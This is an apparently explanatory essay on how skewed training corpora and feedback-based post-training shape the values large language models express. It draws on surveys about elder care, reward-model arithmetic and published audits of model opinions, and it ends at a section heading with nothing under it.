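# Can large language models represent collective human values when their training data are skewed?

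## What it would mean for a model to represent people's values

A large language model is a program that learns to predict text and can then answer questions and hold conversations. The text it learns from, called its training corpus, represents some languages, countries and classes far more than others. Its developers then adjust it with feedback from fairly small groups of people. Researchers and companies have nonetheless proposed using such models to estimate public opinion, advise people of every background, and speak for individuals in policy discussions. Whether a model can do any of this for a whole public depends partly on how the skew in its training affects its answers. It also depends on what "represent" and "collective values" mean, since both terms have several quite different meanings.

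An eighty-year-old woman tells her doctors that she wants no more treatment. Her son disagrees and asks a chatbot to help him write a letter to persuade the hospital to continue it. Should the chatbot help him override her?

Blackhall, Murphy and colleagues (1995), in *Ethnicity and Attitudes Toward Patient Autonomy*, asked a closely related question of 800 people aged 65 or over at senior centers in Los Angeles County, 200 from each of four ethnic groups. The question was who should mainly decide whether to use machines that could briefly prolong the life of a patient dying of cancer. The share who chose the patient was 65% among European Americans, 60% among African Americans, 41% among Mexican Americans and 28% among Korean Americans. Most Korean Americans (57%) chose the family. The respondents were volunteers surveyed three decades ago, so the percentages are a poor guide to opinion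 today, but gaps this large are hard to attribute to sampling.

Countries differ as well. Interviewers for the World Values Survey, which has polled people about their beliefs since 1981, ask whether children have a duty to take care of an ill parent. In China in 2018, by the raw counts of the World Values Survey (2023), about 98% agreed. In the Netherlands in 2022 the World Values Survey (2024) counted 12% who agreed and 54% who disagreed. Czechs split among themselves: in the World Values Survey file for 2022, 56% agreed, 29% took neither side and 15% disagreed. (A duty to care is not a right to overrule, of course. Plenty of people would say that caring for a parent means doing as she asks.)

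The chatbot should not base its answer on the son's nationality, because people in the same country want different things. *Who Decides* (Alden, Friend and colleagues, 2018) surveyed about 290 middle-aged city dwellers in each of seven countries, from Australia to Thailand. In every country, a good number of people wanted to be involved in their own medical decisions, and those people tended to want their families less involved. Among the older kidney patients in *Family dynamics in a multi-ethnic Asian society*, 26% wanted to leave the final decision entirely to family or physician and 38% wanted to make it alone, but only 27% said they usually did decide alone. What a society does can differ from what its members want, sometimes painfully. A health professional in Ethiopia, interviewed for *I Do Not Believe We Should Disclose Everything to an Older Patient*, described an older woman who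 refused an amputation until her family's insistence wore her down.

### How a model is made, and where values get in

Developers build a model in two stages, and the first and larger is pretraining. Software cuts the corpus into short pieces, each a word or part of a word. At every point the model gives a probability to each possible next piece, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the piece that actually came next more probable. This lowers the average of −log p(next piece | everything before it) over the corpus. That average is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each continuation occurs in the text.

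The procedure counts pieces of text rather than people, so a person's weight depends on how much they write, and someone who writes nothing has none. Suppose a hundred people are evenly split over the son's letter, but those who side with the mother write nine-tenths of the posts about such cases. A model that fits these posts perfectly will favor the mother's side nine times in ten when it continues a typical post.

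A model that has only been pretrained has no settled opinion about the letter. It can continue a hospital ethicist's blog or an angry relative's forum post, matching the style of each. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) borrow the phrase "a superposition of perspectives" to describe this in *The Potential and Challenges of Evaluating Attitudes, Opinions, and Values*.

Post-training narrows it down. Developers usually begin with sample conversations that contain good answers, and train the model to imitate them. Then raters compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. A second program, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r that predicts those picks, typically by the formula

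P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

The developers then train the main model to produce answers that score highly. Suppose 60% of raters prefer an answer that defends the mother's refusal and 40% prefer one that helps the son. The formula scores the first answer about 0.4 higher, and a model trained only to maximize its score would defend the mother every time. Developers commonly reduce this effect by adding a penalty for differing too much from the earlier model. Even with the penalty, the finished model can almost always give the answer that only a modest majority of raters preferred.

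People's values can enter a model at several points, first through those who wrote its training text. Much of that text is in English (see the next section) and comes from societies that researchers call WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic), which psychologists have studied far more than others. *Assessing LLMs for Moral Value Pluralism* (Benkler, Mosaphir and colleagues, 2023) uses "WEIRD bias" for the assumption that the values of these societies are universal. But WEIRD societies can differ widely from one another. Czechia and the Netherlands would both qualify, yet they are 44 points apart on the duty to an ill parent.

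Every developer then filters the text. Engineers write rules that discard spam, poor writing and offensive material, and someone has to decide what counts as "poor" or "offensive". These rules might remove a raw forum thread about defying a dying father.

The raters bring their own sense of a good answer, within any instructions from the developer. If none of them grew up in a household where the family decides, perhaps none will mark down an answer that takes the patient's autonomy for granted. Finally, there are the people who write the rules. Some developers train or judge a model's behavior against a written set of principles called a model constitution. OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec. A line in such a document about respecting adults' choices could settle the mother's case before any rater sees it. The public can have views about the rules too. One item in *DeliberationBench*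 (2026) is about whether chatbots should cite guidance from the user's own national organizations even where it contradicts the developer's values.

### What "represent" can mean

A model can represent people by describing them, as a pollster does. For example, it can predict the share of Czechs who would say that children owe an ill parent care, and researchers can check that prediction against a survey. If the model predicted 80% agreeing, 10% neutral and 10% disagreeing, and the survey found 56%, 29% and 15%, the gaps would be 24, 19 and 5 percentage points. Half their sum, 24 points, is the total variation distance, which is the share of answers that would have to change for the two to match.

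Even this fairly clean test has two weaknesses. First, survey organizations publish the share of the whole population that gives each answer (the topline), and a model may have been trained on these figures. A survey that closed after the model's training is much better evidence. Second, a model can match the national figure while being wrong about both the old and the young, if the two errors cancel out.

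Embodying people's values, by contrast, concerns a model's default answers, the ones it gives to value questions when nobody has told it to speak as anyone in particular. A tester can put the survey question to the model many times and in many wordings, and can also give it the son's request and see what it writes. The tester may force a choice from a list or allow free text, shuffle the options, and read either the probability of the answer's first token or the whole reply. Ma and colleagues warn that these design decisions can lead to inconsistent results.

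Comparing a model's default answers with a survey shows whose answers they resemble, but not whose they should resemble. When a public is split, no single answer can match everyone's view. Any fixed reply to the Czech question leaves out at least 44% of Czechs. The model could set out both sides instead, which is often sensible but isn't neutral, because giving the son a balanced summary of views treats his mother's refusal as open to debate.

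A model may also represent someone by acting for them in a decision. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, built AI agents that each interview a person and then argue on that person's behalf in a group discussion. Judging whether such an agent represents the person requires evidence on whether the outcome moved toward what the person had asked for, whether they would stand by what the agent said, and whether they could correct or dismiss it. Theories of political representation also require other conditions, such as authorization.

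Success at one of these does not guarantee success at the others. A lawyer can act well for a client whose values she finds repellent, and a pollster can forecast an election accurately without having authority to cast a vote. A model might likewise predict the answers of elderly Korean Americans very accurately and still, by default, tell their children that the patient should decide.

### What "collective values" can mean

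In the simplest sense, a model represents people's values if it captures the distribution of their present opinions, such as how many favor the patient, how many the family, and how many the physician. Surveys measure this distribution. It includes minority opinions but doesn't determine what to do.

A model can act on the majority view when there is a majority. Among the Mexican Americans whom Blackhall and colleagues interviewed, 45% chose the family and 41% the patient, so neither had one. In the whole sample, 48.5% chose the patient, but only because the researchers recruited the same number of people from each group. If the population were 70% European American and 10% each of the other groups, the same answers would give the patient 58%. The majority view therefore depends on who is counted, and it isn't obvious who should be counted for a chatbot with users in many countries.

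Some political theorists, known as deliberative democrats, would define collective values as what people agree on after discussion, rather than by either figure. They hold that a collective decision earns its legitimacy from an exchange of reasons in which the "unforced force of the better argument" prevails, a phrase from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas that Anthis and colleagues quote. An ordinary survey cannot measure these values, since most respondents have not discussed the question with anyone who disagrees. Researchers have to hold the discussion and record views before and after it. The result will depend on who takes part, and critics have long objected that real discussions favor speakers who already have status. An elderly mother who defers to her son at home, for example, may well defer to him in a meeting.

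People's values could also mean what people would want if they were better informed. This is different from what they would want after discussion, because a person can learn the facts from a leaflet without talking to anyone, and a group can reach agreement on false premises. In the life-support case, the relevant facts include what the machines do and how it feels to be on one. Blackhall and colleagues found that people who had been seriously ill themselves were more likely to favor telling a patient the diagnosis, even after allowing for ethnicity and education. This is only weak evidence about informed opinion, because people who have been seriously ill may differ from others in other ways. Researchers can get better evidence by giving some respondents the facts and comparing their answers with those of respondents who did not get them, though someone must still choose the facts. This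 reading is the easiest to abuse, because anyone can claim that the public would agree with them if it knew more.

### The surveys that serve as yardsticks

Most tests of models rely on a few large surveys. The main one for comparing countries is the World Values Survey, whose eighth round began in January 2024. Between 2017 and 2022, it and its sister project, the European Values Study, interviewed more than 156,000 people in 92 countries and regions. National teams draw their samples by different procedures, and in that period the World Values Survey required an effective sample of at least 1,200 from any country with more than two million people, whether China or Czechia. That is enough to estimate a national percentage, but it leaves few respondents in narrower groups, such as rural women over seventy.

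For the United States, researchers often use the General Social Survey, which has tracked public opinion since 1972. Its long interviews (a median of two hours in 2018) have become harder to get. Morgan (2020), in *Response Rates and Representativeness*, reports that the response rate stayed mostly between 75% and 79% for over two decades from 1975, but had fallen to 59.5% by 2018. Wells, Sparkman and Bautista (2026), in *GSS 2024 AmeriSpeak Oversample*, put the 2024 rate at 44.6%, with 3,309 respondents in the main sample. Morgan compared the survey with census data up to 2018 and found no visible loss of demographic balance, but people who refuse a two-hour interview may still differ from those who accept in ways that a census does not record. The survey also moved partly from face-to-face interviews to the web after 2020. The General Social Survey's *What's New in 2024* recommends a warning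 that shifts in opinion since 2021 may come from the change of method.

The other American yardstick is the American Trends Panel, made up of adults whom Pew Research Center recruits by post from randomly chosen addresses. Its August 2026 survey had a cumulative response rate of 3%, according to Pew's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2026). Only 12% of the people Pew originally approached responded to the recruitment survey, 74% of those it then invited agreed to join, 40% of those who joined were still active, and 92% of the panelists sampled in August answered. Pew weights respondents to match the population on age, education, race, religion, party, past vote and volunteering. Weighting can correct imbalances in traits that Pew measures, but it does less about a trait such as distrust of institutions if that trait keeps people from answering and the weighting variables capture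 it poorly. Estimates for small groups are also imprecise. The August survey had 252 respondents born in 2001 or later, with a margin of error of 7.5 points.

Both American surveys are conducted only in English and Spanish, and both exclude people who live in institutions, including nursing homes. The second exclusion leaves out many of the parents affected by a question about overriding an ageing parent.

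A questionnaire can also combine options that we want to distinguish. Hamel, Wu and Brodie (2017), in *Views and Experiences with End-of-Life Medical Care*, report that 88% of adults in Japan and 87% in the United States thought that patients and their families should have a greater say than doctors over treatment at the end of life. The question grouped patients with their families, so a model could match both figures exactly without showing what either public thinks of the son's letter.

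## How skewed text becomes skewed answers

*The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 93% of the text that trained GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020, was in English. Most of that text came from web pages, Wikipedia and digitized books. *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (Kazemi, Gerhardt and colleagues, 2024) cites a count that put English at 49.7% of websites. The two figures measure different things at different dates, but they suggest that a training corpus can be much more English than the web. Hindi has nearly as many native speakers as English (350 million against 380 million) but accounts for 0.04% of websites. Hausa has 54 million native speakers and accounts for 0.0001%.

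Many people write nothing online because they don't use the internet. The UN's telecommunications agency, ITU (2026), estimates that 6.3 billion people, or 76% of the world's population, use it in 2026, and that 2 billion do not. 王 (2026) reports ITU's breakdown for the Chinese news agency Xinhua in *国际电信联盟：2026年全球网民约63亿*. In high-income countries 93% of people are online, compared with 32% in low-income countries. The gap between urban and rural areas is smaller (82% against 63%), and the gap between men and women is smaller still (79% against 74%). Among people aged 15 to 24 the figure is 86%, against 74% for all other ages combined, so these figures don't show how many of the very old are online. Many people who do use the internet only read what others write. Johnson and colleagues list money, literacy, disability, education and secure housing among the things that affect who contributes.

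Developers then filter the text they collect. One common "quality" filter is a small program that learns to tell reference text, such as Wikipedia and books, from ordinary web pages. It keeps the pages that most resemble the reference text. In 2022, Suchin Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt GPT-3's filter and ran it on articles from American high school newspapers. The filter favored articles from larger schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas. So a filter can unintentionally add a class skew even within a single language and country.

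The raters in post-training are a much smaller group than the people who wrote the training text. OpenAI reported in 2022 that it had hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) makes the general point that training on feedback aligns a model with the annotators who supplied it, so a group that over-represents some demographics can bias the model. Raters also disagree with one another. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, cite disagreement rates of 37% and 23% among trained raters in two early projects.

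### Web text and accuracy in 21 languages

The evidence so far does not show that skewed text produces skewed answers. In 2021, Johnson and colleagues used their early access to GPT-3 to have it summarize texts from several cultures. It described Australia's firearms policy as a threat to liberty and turned a humanitarian appeal by Angela Merkel into a case for controlling immigration. It changed the values in UN and UNESCO documents less. These results are roughly what one would expect from a model trained on a lot of American text. But the researchers chose the texts and interpreted the summaries themselves, and they had no otherwise identical model trained on a different corpus for comparison.

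Kazemi and colleagues tested for this link using 94 questions from the World Values Survey and 21 pairs of a country and a language, such as Kenya and Swahili. For each pair, they asked GPT-4o, in that language, to answer on the survey's scale as a citizen of that country would, and averaged three runs. They counted an answer as an error if it differed from the survey's average by at least half of that average. Then they compared each pair's error rate with the logarithm of the language's share of websites.

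Error rates were lower for languages with more text on the web. Web presence accounted for 44% of the variance in GPT-4o's error rates, and the error rate for the languages with the least web text was more than five times that for the languages with the most. For the older GPT-4-turbo, web presence accounted for 72% of the variance.

The measure of error is rather crude because it depends on which way the scale is numbered. Suppose Kenyans average 8 on a ten-point scale and the model answers 5. The error is 37.5% of the survey average, which is below the 50% cutoff, so the answer passes. If the questionnaire had numbered the scale in the opposite direction, the two figures would be 3 and 6, and the same answer would be off by 100% and fail. The cutoff is also arbitrary, as Kazemi and colleagues acknowledge. The relationship grows stronger as the cutoff rises to about 60% and then weakens.

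Even a perfect measure would not establish the cause, because languages with little web text differ from English and German in many other ways. GPT-4o may process Hausa poorly and so misinterpret the question, despite having learned a fair amount about Nigerian values from English sources. Politics is another possible cause. The countries with the largest errors included Nigeria, which the monitoring group Freedom House rates "partly free", and Zimbabwe, Ethiopia and Tajikistan, which it rates "not free". People there may post opinions that differ from what they tell an interviewer in private, in which case more text from the same countries might not help. Removing Portuguese, Spanish and English, which people speak in many countries, also weakened the correlation.

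Kazemi and colleagues used the same website counts for GPT-4-turbo and the newer GPT-4o, yet the relationship was much weaker in GPT-4o. Between the two models, error rates in low-resource languages fell by about 10 percentage points relative to those in high-resource languages. Part of that relative gain came from GPT-4o doing worse on well-resourced languages, especially American English. How OpenAI built the model evidently matters, as well as how much text the web holds. To find out which part of that process matters, a researcher has to change the training and keep everything else the same.

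### How training turns 60% into 98%

Some of the distortion is a matter of arithmetic. Take the earlier example of the son's letter, in which 60% of raters prefer answer A, which defends his mother's refusal, and 40% prefer answer B, which helps him overrule her. The exact gap between the two scores is ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405. The penalty for departing from the starting model is a weight β times a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved, and training maximizes the expected score minus that penalty. Xiao and colleagues work from the known solution to that problem, which for two answers comes to

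odds of A after training = odds of A before training × e^(0.405/β).

Since e^0.405 is 1.5, the raters' odds of preferring A, the last factor is 1.5 raised to the power 1/β. If the starting model was equally likely to give either answer and β is 1, the trained model gives A with odds of 1.5 to 1, or 60% of the time. If β is 0.1 and the raters' opinions are unchanged, the factor is 1.5 to the tenth power, about 58, and the model gives A about 98% of the time.

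The starting point matters too.

| Chance of A before training | After, with β = 1 | After, with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 86% |
| 50% | 60% | 98% |
| 90% | 93% | 99.8% |

With the heavier penalty, a model that began with a 10% chance of answering A ends at 14%, so almost all the skew from pretraining remains, although most raters prefer A. With the lighter penalty, the raters' modest majority becomes nearly total wherever the model began. A β of about 0.16 would bring the first row to roughly 60%, and a β of 1 brings the second row there. No β could bring the third row to 60%, because it starts above that and training on these raters can only raise the chance of A. A developer normally sets one β for all questions, though the model starts with a different probability on each.

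Xiao and colleagues use "preference collapse" for the extreme outcome in which minority preferences almost disappear. They looked for the conditions for this collapse in two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, by sampling pairs of replies to the same prompt. The starting models' relative probabilities for the two replies were mostly close to 0 or 1, while the reward models' preferences were much more moderate. The extreme probabilities may come from differences in reply length, which Xiao and colleagues suggest as a possible cause, rather than from a collapse of opinion. A reply's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a long reply is usually far less probable than a short one.

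Many replies can express the same view, so a model may still voice an opinion even if it almost never produces one particular text expressing it. The formula also describes where training would end if it ran to completion, and developers often stop earlier. Xiao and colleagues argue that stopping early reduces the bias without removing it, because the target itself is biased. Their remedy replaces the penalty with a bonus for spreading probability across replies, which makes the target 60 to 40 regardless of the starting model. The plain version led OPT-1.3B to write unreadable text. A modified version cut the mismatch with the reward model's preferences by 29% in Llama-2-7B and 41% in OPT-1.3B. This brings a model closer to its raters, whether or not they represent the public.

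Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, deliberately trained versions of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 toward each end of six cultural dimensions, such as individualism versus collectivism. Their questions describe everyday decisions with two reasonable options, one for each end of a dimension. Models that learned by imitating sample answers chose the trained side on nearly all held-out questions long before finishing a first pass through the training data. The shift carried over to questions about work and family, two topics the researchers had kept out of training.

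The models also became worse at taking the other side on request. In most failures, they could no longer tell which option matched the view they were told to adopt; only a small share were refusals. Extra training on that recognition task alone restored much of the ability and left the default answers mostly unchanged. If this held for the son's letter, a model trained hard on individual choice might make a poor case for a family decision, even when a family asked for one. But Dierking and colleagues deliberately made the training signal one-sided, while companies mix many aims in post-training, so the experiment does not estimate how far any released model has shifted.

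### When raters want different things

A reward model gives each answer one score, although the people whose comparisons trained it may want different things. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't given to the reward model, including who the rater is. They prove that when there is hidden context, standard training on comparisons ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers it to another available answer, averaged over the other answers. The proof assumes unlimited data and comparisons between randomly chosen pairs of answers.

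With two answers, this is majority rule, but with three, the majority's first choice can lose. Suppose a third answer, M, offers to help the family arrange a meeting with the doctors. Of 100 raters, 55 rank the answers A, M, B and the other 45 rank them M, B, A. A beats both M and B by 55 to 45. But M beats B by 100 to 0, so M wins an average of 72.5% of its comparisons against 55% for A, and the reward model scores M highest. Without B, A would score highest. The answer the model learns to give therefore depends on whether the developers include B, even though no rater ranks B first.

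Comparisons also record only which answer a person prefers, not how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and learns from its mostly high-income customers. Those customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose one unit of benefit from seeing the information and 20% gain ten. Including it helps by an average of 1.2 units per user, but the chatbot learns to leave it out because 80% of comparisons favor answers without it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover average benefit from comparisons alone. They don't see this purely as a defect, since extremists could dominate a system that gave full weight to the most intense preferences.

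Raters can also gain by misreporting. In the three-answer example, if the 55 supporters of A pretend to like M least, M's average falls to 45% and A wins with 55%. A developer can at least detect hidden disagreement by training a model to predict a range of scores for each answer instead of one. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on a dataset in which some comparisons were about helpfulness and others about harmlessness. Differences between the answers explained 89% and 77% of the variation in scores when they trained on each part alone, but 53% when they combined the two. The hidden difference was in the raters' instructions, so it is still unclear how well the method detects differences in people's values.

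### Changing the mixture and holding the rest fixed

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence on skew by controlling whose opinions went into training. They used OpinionQA, a set of questions from Pew's American Trends Panel, and compared two groups at a time: Democrats and Republicans (including people who lean toward either party), college graduates and people with at most a high school education, and evangelical Protestants and everyone else. They kept only questions on which the two groups' most common answers fell on opposite sides of the scale, which left 200 questions for party, 156 for education and 104 for religion.

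Half the questions in each set were "covered", meaning that Liu and colleagues had an AI model reword each one 25 times and trained only on the rewordings. The other half never appeared in training in any form. For each pair of groups, they built 11 corpora, varying the share of examples that carried the first group's answer, p, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

The experiments used three base models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B-Base and OLMo-2-7B) and three training methods. In imitation, or supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce a given answer. Comparison training used direct preference optimization, which raises the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one without a separate reward model. Reward training used GRPO, in which the model produces eight answers to a question and those that match a target answer earn a reward. The five training paths were imitation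 alone, imitation followed by one of the other methods, and imitation followed by both in either order. Every stage before the last used an evenly split corpus, so that the mixture varied only in the final stage.

The agreement score counts the questions on which the model's likeliest answer matches each group's most common answer, n₁ and n₂:

Agr(p) = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂).

A score of 0.5 means that the model sides with each group equally often. The amplification score measures how far agreement overshoots the mixture:

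Amp(p) = Agr(p) − p when p > 0.5, and p − Agr(p) when p < 0.5.

If 70% of the examples carry Democratic answers and the model sides with Democrats on 85 questions and Republicans on 15, agreement is 0.85 and amplification is 0.15, or 15 points. The results below are averages, in points, over the three models and three pairs of groups.

| Training path | Covered questions | Uncovered questions |
|---|---|---|
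| Imitation | +15.4 | −5.0 |
| Imitation, then comparison | +16.5 | −6.6 |
| Imitation, then reward | +8.9 | −7.7 |
| Imitation, comparison, reward | +4.4 | −10.3 |
| Imitation, reward, comparison | +12.9 | −8.8 |

On covered questions, the models amplified the imbalance in 44 of the 45 combinations of model, path and pair of groups. The exception was Qwen on education with comparison training last, at −5.7. The skewed corpus also shifted answers to questions it did not cover. These answers moved toward the better-represented group, mainly as p rose from 0.3 to 0.7, but generally by less than the mixture itself changed.

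The scoring produces some of this overshoot by itself. If a model learned a 70% mixture perfectly and gave the Democratic answer a probability of 70% on every question, its most likely answer would always be the Democratic one. Its agreement score would then be 1.0 and its amplification 30 points. When Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis with the models' full probabilities, amplification fell for all five paths, most for imitation, but persisted. This check is also imperfect, because it compares the model with the groups' real answers, which are often similar. If Democrats split 55 to 45 on a question and Republicans 45 to 55, a model at 70 to 30 still gets the maximum agreement score.

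Their data on confidence are better evidence that some training concentrates a model's answers. Confidence runs from 0, when all options are equally likely, to 1, when the model is certain. With an evenly split corpus, average confidence was below 0.25 after imitation alone, about 0.7 after comparison training, and over 0.9 after comparison followed by reward training. On a question with two options, a confidence of 0.7 means the model splits its probability roughly 95 to 5. The imitation result seems to come mostly from a model reproducing its corpus and a scoring rule exaggerating the corpus's skew, while comparison training made the models much surer than the corpus warranted.

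Liu and colleagues reduced the overshoot by training models to write out their reasoning before answering. Agreement on covered questions then stayed close to the mixture, though the models still agreed more often with whichever group supplied more of the examples. Even with this closer match overall, reasoning made the models more confident in their individual answers.

### Undoing a preference, and passing it on

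A developer may be able to correct a lopsided model by training it further on balanced data. Liu and colleagues used imitation to create eleven versions of Llama whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99, then gave each a final round of training on every mixture. When that final round also used imitation, all eleven versions reached equal agreement at some mixture between 40% and 60%.

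Comparison training shifted the versions less. Each version stayed close to where it started when trained on a balanced corpus, and strongly partisan versions needed a clear majority of examples from the other side to agree equally with both. When comparison and reward training were combined, some versions never reached equal agreement on any mixture. With reward training last, this happened to 4 of the 11 Llama versions, 5 of the Qwen versions and 8 of the OLMo versions.

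That path also has the lowest amplification in the table, but this more likely reflects inertia than fairness, which fits what Liu and colleagues propose. After comparison training, the model is so confident that its eight sampled answers tend to be the same. They then earn the same reward, so the model has little to learn from in the last stage. If it barely responds to a skewed corpus, it will also barely respond to one meant to correct the skew.

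Models with the same final agreement score can also differ in how readily they change their answers when instructed to, and an audit that records only that score would miss this. Liu and colleagues instructed models to ignore the question and pick the other group's answer. Among models that were trained in two stages and ended up neutral, those that had been neutral all along switched answers on 58% of the relevant questions. Those that had started out Republican or Democratic switched on 7% and 5%, respectively.

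Preferences also spread from model to model. Developers often train a small "student" model on answers from a larger "teacher". Liu and colleagues had pairs of teachers with opposite leanings answer 5,000 questions from each of three ordinary test sets, covering common sense, general knowledge and school arithmetic, then trained three smaller models on the answers. Students of the two teachers differed in the same direction as the teachers did, for every training path, test set, pair of groups and student model compared. This was true even of students trained only on worked arithmetic problems, so removing every opinion question from the teacher's output would not have prevented the spread.

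All of these models are small by current standards, with at most 8 billion parameters, and the questions are American and multiple-choice. Liu and colleagues still found amplification when they mixed in general training data and when they started from post-trained models. The more serious limit is that each group's most common answer stands for the whole group. If 51% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans agree with a statement, the corpus shows every Democrat agreeing and every Republican disagreeing, so the Republicans who side with most Democrats are left out.

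### What an evenly split corpus leaves unsettled

In these experiments, skewed training data led to skewed answers fairly consistently, at least in post-training, but balanced data did not always lead to balanced answers. When models trained on evenly split corpora answered directly, their agreement scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.58 on covered questions and from 0.29 to 0.67 on uncovered ones. Some of that spread is noise, since the religion sets had only 52 questions each, but a score of 0.29 is hard to explain by chance alone.

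Even a score of exactly 0.5 would not show that a model is balanced on individual questions, because it could give the Democratic answer with near certainty on half of them and the Republican answer with near certainty on the rest. Small accidents may determine which party's answer it gives to a particular question. Each covered question had 25 rewordings, so an exactly even split was impossible. With the penalty weight of 0.1 that Liu and colleagues used in comparison training, the formula above would turn a split of 14 to 11 into a probability of about 92% for the more common answer.

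Someone also has to decide what counts as a balanced corpus. One split equally between evangelical Protestants and everyone else would give evangelicals far more weight than their share of Americans, while one proportional to population would leave them a minority that training might then shrink further. Dierking and colleagues propose that developers specify how often each perspective should appear in a model's answers and train directly toward that target. In their tests, this moved the models' answers closer to the chosen distribution while still raising the reward on a separate dimension. The method addresses the shrinking of minority views, but the developer still has to choose how often each view should appear.

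## Whose answers models give by default

Companies say little about the text and raters used to train their models, so outsiders mostly cannot check the training mixture and have to examine the models' answers instead. Researchers give a model survey questions and compare the distribution of its answers with that of people in a country or group. To estimate the model's distribution, they can read the probability it assigns to each option's letter, ask each question many times and count the answers, or have the model write a percentage for each option.

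### Two ways to score the match

Suppose 100 people answer a question with four options, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", and split 40, 30, 20 and 10. The model's answers split 0, 90, 10 and 0. To match the model, 40 people would have to move one step from the first option to the second, 20 from the third to the second, and 10 from the fourth to the third. That is an average of 0.7 steps per person, which is the 1-Wasserstein distance between the two sets of answers. The largest possible distance on four options is 3, when everyone moves from one end to the other.

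Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, turn this distance into a score for a question with N options and average it over all questions:

score = 1 − distance / (N − 1).

Here it comes to 1 − 0.7/3 = 0.77, which sounds respectable even though half of the people chose one of the two end answers and the model never gives either.

The other common measure ignores the order of the options. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, use 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance. If p and q are the shares of people and of model answers for an option, and m is the average of the two, the distance is

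√( ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m) ),

where each sum runs over the options. With logarithms to base 2, as here, it lies between 0 and 1. In the example it is 0.61, so the score is 0.39.

If everyone answers "a great deal", a model that always picks "a fair amount" is closer to the public than one that always picks "not at all". Both get a Jensen-Shannon score of zero, because that measure ignores the order of the options. The Wasserstein score takes order into account and gives the first model 0.67 and the second zero. This seems fairer, but giving partial credit for nearby answers also rewards a model for staying near the middle. The table scores three possible models against the same public, whose answers split 40/30/20/10.

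| Model's answers (%) | Wasserstein score | Jensen-Shannon score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 / 90 / 10 / 0 | 0.77 | 0.39 |
| 100 / 0 / 0 / 0 | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| 25 / 25 / 25 / 25 | 0.83 | 0.80 |

The third model, which picks answers at random, does best on both measures, and the second, which always gives the public's most common answer, does worst. A model with no opinions can therefore score high, which matters for interpreting some of the early results.

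### The audits of 2023

Santurkar and colleagues built OpinionQA, the question set used in the last section's training experiments, from 1,498 questions in 15 of Pew's American polls. They compared the answers of nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with those of the American public and 60 groups within it. The answers of all 60 groups were closer to those of the public as a whole than any model's were. Most of the models were about as far from the public as Democrats are from Republicans on climate change.

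Models that had only been pretrained came closest to people with lower incomes and moderate politics, while OpenAI's post-trained models came closest to liberals and to well-educated people with high incomes. The pretrained davinci scored 0.772 for similarity to very conservative Americans and 0.774 for similarity to liberals, while the later text-davinci-003 scored 0.661 and 0.721. The later model was closer to liberals than to very conservative Americans, but it was further from liberals than davinci was, largely because it typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option. For example, its approval of Joe Biden was above 99%, which does not match how liberals answer. The two models differ in more than post-training, so comparing them cannot show how large the effect of human feedback is.

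All nine models were a poor match for people aged 65 and over, widowed people, and those who often attend religious services. These groups include many of the parents whose care a chatbot might be asked about. Almost none of the raters OpenAI described for InstructGPT were over 65, though Santurkar and colleagues caution that OpenAI's commercial models may have had different raters. The liberal lean did not extend to every topic, as text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 were closer to conservatives on religion.

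Durmus and colleagues extended the method to other countries with GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 questions from Pew's global polls and the World Values Survey. They tested one model from Anthropic, where they worked. Its answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some countries in Europe and South America. Its answers were also much more lopsided than those of any country's public. When asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, the model gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, whereas 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose the economy.

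*Which Humans?*, by Atari, Xue and colleagues, compared 1,000 answers from a GPT model to each World Values Survey question with the answers of 94,278 people in 65 nations. The researchers calculated how closely each nation's average answers tracked the model's across all the questions, then correlated this similarity with an existing index of the nations' cultural distance from the United States, available for 49 of them. The correlation was −0.70, so the further a country was from American culture, the less the model's answers tended to resemble those of its people.

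Other measures predicted the resemblance as well or better. It had a correlation of 0.85 with national income per person, 0.85 with the UN's index of human development and 0.69 with the share of people online. Rich countries, connected countries and countries culturally close to the United States are largely the same countries, so these correlations cannot tell us which of the three matters. Atari and colleagues describe the pattern as "WEIRD in, WEIRD out", but their evidence concerns only what comes out. (The last section took up the training side.)

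### What newer models do

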